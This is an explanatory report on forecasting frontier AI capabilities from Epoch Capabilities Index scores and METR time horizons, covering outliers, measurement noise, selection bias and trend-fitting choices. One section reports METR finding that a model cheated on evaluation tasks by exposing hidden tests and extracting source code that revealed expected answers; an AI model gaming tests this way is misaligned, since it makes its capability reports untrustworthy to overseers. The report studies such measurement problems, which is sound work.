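# Forecasting Frontier AI Capabilities: Extending a Trend and Shrinking Outlying Results Toward It

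## The forecasting problem when a model departs from the trend

Forecasting frontier AI capabilities means estimating how well future frontier models (the most capable available at a given date) will perform, mostly from the record of earlier ones. Research institutes, AI companies and traders on prediction markets commonly start by plotting the scores of past frontier models against their release dates, drawing a line through the points and extending it. Forecasting becomes harder when a new model scores far above or below the line, because the score reflects both the model's capability and measurement error, and the forecaster can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

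Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a well-documented case of a model departing from the trend. In its system card, a report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic combined results from hundreds of tests into one score per model and plotted the scores of its successive best models by date. The earlier models lay close to a straight line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump, reads Mythos Preview's score from the chart as about 161, when the line stood near 155. Anthropic later put the gap at about 5.8 points above a line rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model arrived roughly five months early. The error bars were wide, and Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether later models would keep up the new pace. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, it announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only about one point above the old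 line.

A forecaster can extrapolate from the raw estimate of 161, or first move it partway back toward 155 because part of the gap is probably measurement error. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage.

### What the scores report

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its result is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that models of widely different ability get nearly the same score once results approach 0% or 100%. This makes single benchmarks poorly suited to long forecasts. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the problem by estimating one score per model jointly from many benchmarks of differing difficulty. Its units are arbitrary, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.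 Anthropic's version, the AECI, adds internal benchmarks, and its scores do not exactly match those of the public index.

The other common measure is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it from the model's successes and failures on tasks of known length. The paper gives a horizon of around 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model released in April 2025. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long the model can work alone, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. According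 to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown from seconds to hours since 2019. On an axis marked in equal minutes, the early models would all lie flat along the bottom, so forecasters use a logarithmic scale. Equal distances on this scale represent equal multiples, so one hour to two takes up the same space as eight hours to sixteen. Anything that doubles at regular intervals makes a straight line, and METR's 2025 paper found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. Errors are also multiples, and one of the paper's main authors wrote on METR's website that the error bars are usually about a factor of two in each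 direction, and wider for recent models. The ECI doesn't need a logarithmic scale because its own scale is already linear. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon.

A forecaster fits a trend line to frontier models' scores against their release dates, and a model's residual is how far its score falls above or below that line. Epoch AI lists thirteen reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) that set or matched the highest score on the index between September 2024 and June 2026. A least-squares line through them rises by about 14 points a year. GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, scored 150.3 against the line's 152.4, a residual of about minus two. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 161.7 against 160.1, a residual of plus 1.6. None of the thirteen is much more than two points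 from the line.

An outlier is a point whose residual is large compared with this ordinary scatter. Its cause may be a bad measurement, an unusual model or the start of a new trend. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a record ECI of 174, and noted that this was higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. The line through the thirteen models reaches about 168 by that date. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI periodically re-estimates its scores, but the six-point gap is about three times the largest residual among the models used to fit the line.

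### Three questions in one surprise

Discussions of a new model tend to conflate three questions: how capable the model is, how it will do on a test it hasn't taken yet, and how capable the best model will be in a year. Forecasters should treat the same residual differently for each question.

When estimating the model's own capability, a forecaster has the most reason to discount the residual if the measurement is weak. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's data were too easy for Mythos Preview, and few were hard enough to measure its capability precisely. High scores also attract attention because they are high, and luck is more likely to have raised a score at the top of the chart than one in the middle. Shrinkage keeps a fraction of the residual, and that fraction is smaller when the measurement is noisier relative to the real differences between models. If the fraction were a half, Mythos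 Preview would keep 2.9 of its 5.8 points. Knowledge about the model can justify keeping more. In *Claude Mythos #3*, a review in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that nobody should have been surprised, because Mythos is larger than the models used to fit the trend and so gains from its size as well as its date. On that view, much of the residual is real and would appear again on a fresh set of benchmarks.

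A model's general score is a fair starting point for predicting its result on a test it hasn't taken, because benchmark scores correlate strongly even across subjects, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* observes. But the general score can still put two models in the wrong order on a particular subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a general ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has one of 164, but Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 164 and Fable 5.1 167 on the software benchmarks alone. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found this lean toward software across most generations of Claude models. How far a model departs from the trend also varies by subject. On an index that Epoch AI made from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about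 seven months ahead of trend, compared with five on Anthropic's general index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. To predict Mythos Preview's score on a new cybersecurity test, a forecaster would do better to start from its other cybersecurity results than from its release date.

A modest residual can greatly change the forecast for the best model a year ahead, because that forecast depends on the slope of the trend. Suppose a forecaster treats 2.9 points of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend line as real and the rest as noise. Those 2.9 points may come from the model's unusual size, with its successors returning to the old pace, in which case the year-ahead forecast stays on the old line. Alternatively, Anthropic's progress may have sped up after Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The faster trend would then have opened the 2.9-point gap in only four and a half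 months, a gain on the old line of about 7.9 points a year. Twelve months after Mythos Preview, the gap would be nearly 11 points. Both explanations give the same estimate of Mythos Preview's own capability. A forecaster who gives the faster trend a one-in-four chance should raise the average forecast for the following year by almost three points and also allow for a result far above the line.

As an exercise, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes Mythos Preview's eight-point jump over the previous Claude model at face value, converts it into a time horizon of 87 hours and lets the horizon double every month. By the end of 2026, models in this scenario complete tasks that would take a person about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Even the starting point is uncertain, because the previous model had a horizon of about 12 hours and Epoch AI's rule of five points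 to a doubling would put Mythos Preview at roughly 36 hours. METR cannot say which figure is closer, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The essay does not consider the scenario likely and judges that Mythos Preview is probably an outlier, but it still concludes that very fast progress now looks much more feasible. These views are consistent if one judges the model separately from the trend.

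### True capability and the published score

Forecasts also differ in their target. One target is true capability, meaning the average score a model would get if the same kind of measurement were repeated many times with fresh tasks. This is narrower than capability in the everyday sense. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every available measure captures something related to capability but not identical to it. Shrinkage does not close that gap, because it deals only with the noise in the measure a forecaster has chosen.

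The other target is the number that an organisation publishes. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* resolves to the highest score that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December 2026. Traders at one point gave a 33% chance to a result of 175 or more, and 45% after further trading. The payout is the same whether or not luck raised the score. Once Epoch AI had published 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, a trader could believe that new benchmarks would give the model a score closer to 171 and still expect the market to settle at 174 or higher.

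Published scores are sometimes revised, and forecasters have to allow for this. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a news site, reported Epoch AI's score for Claude Fable 5 as 161; Epoch AI's later table has 162.5. Epoch AI fits the index to all its data at once, so new results for other models can shift a model's score even when it has no new results of its own. Epoch AI also changes its method from time to time. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes one such change. Neither process is shrinkage toward the trend line, so forecasters have no reason to expect revisions to move surprising scores back to it.

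A shrunken estimate is a forecast of what a new measurement would show. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new, larger set of tasks. The estimates changed, but most of the new ones fell inside the old confidence intervals. A forecaster who had shrunk the earlier estimates could fairly have tested the shrunken values against the new ones. Shrinkage does not correct the earlier estimates, which remain correct reports of how the models did on the old tasks.

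### Trusting the line or the new point

The case for keeping to the trend line is that any single measurement is imprecise. METR's published horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the METR author quoted above says they have no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The author thinks the data do support the slope over several years, because errors of this size matter little on a trend that spans several orders of magnitude. Results after Mythos Preview seemed to support keeping to the line. Opus 4.7 landed almost exactly on Anthropic's old line, and Mowshowitz wrote in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, "Straight lines on graphs somehow still undefeated." In June 2026 Anthropic judged that the AI research abilities of its next Mythos model were on the expected trendline. However, Opus 4.7 came out nine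 days after Mythos Preview and scored below it, so its result could show that Anthropic's other models had not jumped, but not whether the frontier had begun to move faster.

But trends sometimes change slope. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI scores to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model released in December 2024, has an ECI of 142.7 in Epoch AI's table, compared with 135.2 for the best non-reasoning model of that month. Non-reasoning models were gaining six points a year, so o1 was more than a year ahead of them. The index did not exist at the time, but a forecaster who had these scores and shrank every outlying result toward the trend would have adjusted o1's score sharply downward. Later reasoning models improved from o1's level at more than twice the earlier rate. Defenders of shrinkage can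 point out that the trend line would also have moved as new models were added to the fit, but this would have taken several releases. That delay is what critics mean when they say the method guarantees late recognition of real change.

Mythos Preview now looks less like an isolated point than it did in April. In the autumn of 2026, after an investigation inside Anthropic, METR reported that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone would fit a one-time jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. The interval is wide and Anthropic redacted parts of the analysis, but a forecaster who had discounted Mythos Preview's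 departure from the trend in April and not revisited it would have missed this evidence of faster progress.

Both camps accept that scores are noisy and that trends change. They disagree about what share of past departures this large faded when someone measured again. That share depends first on the size of the measurement error, which a forecaster can judge only by looking at how METR and Epoch AI produce their scores.

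## Building the data series and measuring its noise

A time horizon comes from a fitted curve, so its error depends on the tasks METR chose, the human completion times it assigned to them and the shape of the curve. METR's second suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. Sixty-six are very short software tasks. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, and five come from RE-Bench, which contains machine-learning research tasks where the aim is to improve a result as much as possible.

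METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. Where it has no usable times, an expert estimates the length instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of such tasks at 29%. METR then runs the AI model on every task several times and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices gives eight attempts as typical, while METR's website gives six.

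### From passes and fails to a horizon

METR assumes that a model's chance of success, p, falls smoothly as the task's length, t, increases:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR estimates two numbers for each model. The first, h, is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model's probability of success, p, is one half. The second, β, is the slope, and a larger β means success falls faster as tasks get longer. METR chooses the pair that makes the observed passes and fails most likely, after weighting each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four single-task families.

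Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the second factor is 1. At 80% it is (1/4)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those values imply a β of about 0.6. If β were 1, the same 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of three hours.

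Horizons at very high success rates are impractical to measure. METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limits, estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, so every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

METR computes its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates sampling noise by resampling the data. It draws about 80 task families at random, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within each chosen family and attempts within each chosen task. It refits the curve to the resampled data, repeats this many times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. METR resamples families first because a model that passes one task in a family will probably pass the others, and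 treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. With 80 families, any given family is missing from more than a third of the resamples, so the interval will be wider if the horizon depends on one family.

### Turning an interval into σ

Forecasters need the measurement noise as a single number, σ, the standard error of a model's score. Because errors in horizons are multiplicative, σ is easiest to use in doublings. A normal 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so a forecaster can find σ by dividing the upper bound by the lower, taking the base-2 logarithm, and dividing the result by 3.92. The table below uses the intervals METR published in January 2026 for the three older models. The other three intervals come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copied them from METR's data file in October, after a correction to the fit.

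| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | σ in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 0.54 |
| o3 | 2.0 h | 1.2–3.4 h | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 h | 2.0–8.0 h | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 2.7–10.4 h | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 3.3–13.6 h | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 5.3–60.6 h | 0.90 |

For most models, σ is about half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4. Opus 4.6's σ is nearly twice as large, at 0.90 doublings, and this single value describes the noise poorly because the interval is lopsided. The upper bound is five times the estimate, while the lower bound is a little under half of it. Calculating σ separately for each side gives about 0.6 doublings below the estimate and 1.2 above.

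These figures estimate how much a score would change with a fresh set of tasks. A residual, however, compares one model with a line fitted to others that took the same tasks, and all of them share some of the error. If METR's long tasks happen to be easy for AI, every strong model's horizon rises and the line rises too, so the residual hardly changes. METR's data give a rough estimate of the noise that remains when the tasks stay the same. When METR changed its evaluation software, it measured five models on the old tasks with both systems. Each model's two results differed by between 5% and a factor of 1.5, which implies an error of about 0.25 doublings per measurement. Part of that error came from the software rather than chance, since two of the five models did significantly better on the old system.

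For a model in the middle of the suite's range, the σ of a residual is probably between 0.25 and 0.5 doublings. It can't be as low as 0.25 in general, because some tasks suit one model in particular, and the error this causes stays in the residual.

### Why the strongest model is the least well measured

A fitted curve locates the 50% point well when the model passes most tasks shorter than that point and fails most longer ones. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR's curve for Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, still gives a 37% chance of success at that length. The suite therefore has no range of task lengths at which Opus 4.6 nearly always fails, so the model's results do little to rule out a much longer horizon.

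Thirty-one tasks take eight hours or more, and METR has human times for only five of those. METR's Joel Becker said in an interview quoted in Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that adding or removing one task could change Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20. The 14.5-hour figure seems to predate METR's March correction. The interval Lee reported in April was five to 66 hours.

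Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR went from 14 tasks of eight hours or more to 31, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. More attempts on the same tasks would help little, since a model that fails a task seven times will usually fail it an eighth. But METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, if METR can find a programmer willing to spend a month on it.

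Opus 4.6's result also shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon estimate. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons moved by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one RE-Bench task that Opus 4.5 had always failed, and on three others the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so METR's note treats the high scores as legitimate and the 40% drop as a sign of how noisy a small set of tasks is.

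### The slope penalty and the shape of the curve

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit included a penalty on steep slopes. The fitting program maximised ten times the log-likelihood (a measure of how well the curve matches the results) minus the square of the slope, β, so it could select a flatter curve over a steeper one that matched the data slightly better. METR described this as a mistake and has since made the penalty too small to matter.

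The penalty raised strong models' 50% horizons by flattening the fitted curve. Most tasks are much shorter than a strong model's horizon, and the results on those tasks hold the curve in place at those lengths. A flatter curve falls more slowly from there and reaches 50% at a longer task length. For example, if a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 8.4 hours with a β of 0.65 and 10.1 hours, about a fifth longer, with a β of 0.60. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so flattening the curve shortens the horizon. METR's correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so a series that mixes values from before and after March 2026 contains a false slowdown.

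Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted logistic curve, much as the penalty does. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and even a few such failures make a steep curve fit poorly. METR tested this by editing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

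METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the data, including a common slope for all models and curves with no fixed formula. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across these methods, and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most of them gave a lower 50% horizon than the standard curve, by up to 35% for recent models. This variation lies inside the published interval, but the bootstrap doesn't measure it because it fits the same kind of curve to every resample.

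Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They refitted METR's data with a flexible curve shared by all 26 models. Difficulty rose almost in a straight line over most of the range but was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. On their account, going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Horizons in the flat stretch are also imprecise, because a small change in a model's success rate there greatly changes the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This matters most for models of the GPT-4 generation, so a residual of one doubling in 2023 is weaker evidence of unusual capability than one in 2025.

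### Errors in the human times

METR calculates its interval as if each task's length were exact, but the lengths are rough. In its note, METR estimates from tasks that several people completed that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of the true length. Where a researcher estimated the length, 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. Most tasks of eight hours or more have lengths that a researcher estimated.

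Such errors bias the horizons of strong models upward, because the tasks listed as longest are likely to be those whose lengths METR overestimated. If a strong model passes tasks listed at 20 hours that really take ten, its estimated horizon will be too long.

METR's note estimates the size of this effect with SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". The errors in the task lengths can't be removed, but an analyst can measure how the horizon changes when more are added. Starting from the estimated size of the existing errors, the analyst adds random errors to the lengths, creating 200 altered datasets at each level of added noise, and refits the horizon to each. The analyst then fits a curve to the results and extends it back past the real data to the point where the noise would be zero.

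The method estimates that without noise, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 7 hours 38 minutes, a cut of 36%. The fitted curve implies that doubling the noise would raise the horizon by a little over half on average, and the method assumes that removing the noise would divide it by the same factor. When the author added as much noise as the data already contained, the results ranged from no change to a 150% increase. The author warns against relying on the exact figure and can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. As a cruder check, the author capped all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

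Applying SIMEX to the private tasks alone gives 5 hours 20 minutes, at the bottom of the published interval. Picking the lowest of several defensible figures is selecting on the result, as is picking the highest. But most of METR's alternatives also give lower figures than the central estimate of 12 hours, which looks high.

At least one correction goes in the other direction. METR's times come from people who succeeded, and people who gave up on a task would presumably have taken longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that counting the failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by 14%. The estimated doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor multiplies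 every model's horizon by that factor and doesn't change the residuals. The SIMEX result is a bigger problem for forecasters because it lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third but barely changes the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. If it is even roughly right, part of the apparent speed-up in early 2026 was an artefact of the longest tasks.

### When the score depends on how METR treats cheating

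For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of scoring rule matters more than all the statistical uncertainty described so far. METR (2026) evaluated the model in June and found the highest rate of cheating among the public models it had tested with its standard agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

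METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Discarding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) but leaves no data for several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. The three estimates span at least four and a half doublings.

Each rule has a defect. A model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate the model's capability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the tasks on which a model cheats can also bias the estimate, because they aren't a random sample. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. If the rest of the series follows the usual rule, a forecaster should enter 11.3 hours and flag the value.

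METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research work. It based that judgement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Forecasters who cite METR's judgement as evidence that the model was on trend count the trend twice.

### Choosing which models go into the series

Many published trend lines include only models that had the highest score when they came out. Selecting models this way overstates capability on average, even when every measurement is unbiased. Suppose two models are equally capable and their scores have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The higher score will overstate that model's capability by σ/√π, or 0.56σ, on average. Among five equally capable models the highest score is 1.16σ too high on average, and among ten it is 1.54σ too high.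 Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) explains that whoever picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if no single estimate is biased. If σ is half a doubling, the highest-scoring of five equally capable models would appear to have a horizon about 1.5 times its real one.

The bias shrinks when one model really is better. With two models and a true gap of 2σ, the winner's score is too high by 0.21σ on average, and with a gap of 3σ, by 0.06σ. The bias also shrinks when models share their errors, because an easy set of tasks raises all their scores equally and doesn't change which one wins. The figures for equal models are therefore upper limits for most real comparisons.

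If the bias stays constant, it raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. But the bias grows when more companies release competing models, or when σ rises as a suite runs out of hard tasks, and both plausibly happened in 2026. Moving from two equal competitors to ten adds almost a full σ to the expected record, which would make the fitted line steeper even if capabilities had not improved.

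Keeping only record scores also makes the data look less scattered than they are. A lucky score holds the record until another model beats it, so somewhat better models with ordinary luck never enter the series. Epoch AI chose its thirteen reasoning models this way, excluding every score below the running best. This is one reason to distrust the small scatter around its trend line as a measure of how much frontier models differ.

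The alternative is to name the releases in advance, for example every new flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and to keep each one whatever its score. Unlucky measurements then stay in and offset the lucky ones. The line describes typical flagship models rather than the best, so it will sit lower than a line through record scores. The main difficulty is missing data, because METR doesn't test every model. In August 2026 its website listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon. Its January 2026 re-estimates covered only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier data, in part because it left out models that had been far from the frontier.

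Some forecasters instead use the best score available on each day. This suits a question about the highest published score on a given date, but it works poorly for a regression. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, and the model still held the record on 20 March. A daily series would include that one noisy measurement at least 29 times. Standard software would treat the copies as independent and report an error that is far too small. The scores that held the record longest, some of them through luck, would also get the most weight.

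Named releases are the best of these choices for estimating capability. A forecaster predicting a published record can fit the line to named releases and then add back the expected inflation.

### Joining two versions of a benchmark

Benchmarks change while a forecaster is using them. In January 2026 METR replaced its first suite of 170 tasks with the current suite of 228. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, in some cases because a task was confusing or easy to exploit. Scores for the same models moved by different amounts and in different directions. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320.

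Appending the new values to the old ones would distort the trend. Opus 4.5 is 5.7 doublings ahead of that early GPT-4 on the old suite and 6.5 ahead on the new one. Combining GPT-4's old score with Opus 4.5's new one gives 5.9, which is wrong on either scale.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record up to 12 August for problems of this kind. It treats a score as the result of a model, a benchmark version, a prompting method, a computing budget and a scoring procedure, observed on a particular date. Any of the other factors can change the score while the model stays the same, so each should have its own column in the data. Of the 71 numerical observations in the audit's sample, 52 came from METR's second suite. Errors in that suite's tasks or fitting would affect all 52, so they should not be counted as independent evidence of a trend.

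For seven models with horizons on both METR suites, Costa regressed the base-2 logarithm of the new horizon on that of the old one. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If the slope were 1, a forecaster could convert every old horizon to the new suite by multiplying by the same constant. Instead, each doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so capability would seem to grow faster on the new suite for the same models.

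The regression uses only seven models, and leaving out one at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 31 models. The regression also ignores the noise in the old scores. METR's January table gives both values for seven models, and the same calculation on those pairs gives a slope of about 1.26. The March correction may explain the difference, because it lowered the horizons of strong models and raised those of weak ones.

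The link can still fill gaps where METR did not re-estimate a model in January. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, had a horizon of 114 minutes on the old suite, which converts to about 136 minutes using the January pairs. The seven models scatter around the fitted line by roughly 0.37 doublings, so the conversion alone could easily be off by 30%. A forecaster should combine this error with the model's own σ by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If σ is half a doubling, the total is about 0.62 doublings, and the converted score should carry less weight in the fit than a direct measurement.

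METR changed its measurements again in the autumn of 2026. The last model it added to the second suite's chart was Claude Mythos Preview, in May. METR (2026) tested the capability of Claude Opus 5.5 in September on five separate tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new set of METR evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite.

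Longer tasks should give strong models the upper bound that Opus 4.6 lacked. The update also includes open-ended work that a program can't mark. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Human judges also make errors, which may differ from those in automatic pass-or-fail scoring. Before joining the November horizons to the earlier series, a forecaster needs results for the same models on both sets of tasks. These should preferably include weak models as well as strong ones, because a link fitted only to strong models can't show whether the new tasks widen the measured gap between weak and strong models.

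## Choosing a trend line and deciding how far to extend it

Even with a consistent series, a forecaster has to choose how much history to fit, what shape of curve to use and whether to assume the trend will slow. The amount of history matters a great deal for time horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 196 days for a line starting in 2019, 131 days for one starting in 2023 and 89 days for one starting in 2024. The table extends all three lines from Claude Opus 4.5's corrected horizon of 4.9 hours in November 2025.

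| Start of fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon, November 2026 | Horizon, November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 18 h | 65 h |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 34 h | 233 h |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 84 h | 1,440 h |

After one year the highest forecast is nearly five times the lowest, and after two years it is 22 times.

When METR introduced its time-horizon measure, the choice of which years to fit seemed to make little difference. An early version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the growth rate for 2023–2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019–2025. METR noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but the essay *METR Time Horizons* points out that this estimate rested on six data points.

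Some of the later divergence came from the tasks rather than the models. Since 2023, the doubling time has been 165 days on METR's old task suite and 131 days on its new one. The ratio is 1.26, the same as the slope that links the two suites in METR's January data, so the wider gap between weak and strong models on the new tasks accounts for the whole difference. The January figures also predate METR's March correction, which lowered recent horizons most. In a series that covers about six doublings, lowering the final horizon by 20%, the largest correction, would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to roughly 94 days.

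Claude Opus 4.6, the next model to set a record, came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. For that date, the three lines give 6.3, 7.2 and 8.7 hours. METR measured 12 hours, but the interval around that estimate is wide enough to include all three values, so the result could not show which line was right.

A short window picks up a change of pace sooner but measures the slope less precisely. If models scatter around the line by half a doubling, eight evenly spaced releases over two years give the slope a standard error of 0.27 doublings a year, compared with 0.67 for four releases over one year. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, a collection of online notes, AI safety researcher Jacob Hilton suggests making the window as long as the forecast, with one year of data to look one year ahead and five years of data to look five years ahead. He adds that gradually reducing the weight of older data would be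 better than a sharp cutoff.

Epoch AI's table of ECI scores allows a rough test of this rule. Six reasoning models set records in the year up to GPT-5's release in August 2025, and a line through their scores reaches 164.3 one year later. A line through all eleven record scores since GPT-4 in March 2023 reaches 160.5. The best score in the table by August 2026 was 162.5, so the first line was about two points too high and the second about two points too low. The test uses scores that Epoch AI estimated after August 2025, so they weren't available to forecasters at the time.

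### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Judging a curve by how well it fits past scores favours flexible curves, which can fit noise. A better test is a backtest, in which the forecaster fits the curve to data up to some past date and checks its predictions against later scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports backtests of eight curves on four measures of capability.

The first two measures were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the third, a mathematics index, from results on individual questions in several benchmarks. It used a statistical model from educational testing that jointly estimates each AI model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI built the fourth in a similar way from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems on which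 a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

| Curve | Formula for the score at time t | Growth it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | constant pace |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | a jump and a new pace |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two with a break placed by the data | at most one change of pace |
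| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | pace grows in proportion to progress |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | infinite score at date t₀ |

The test uses the logarithms of time horizons, so the straight line means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means that the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially.

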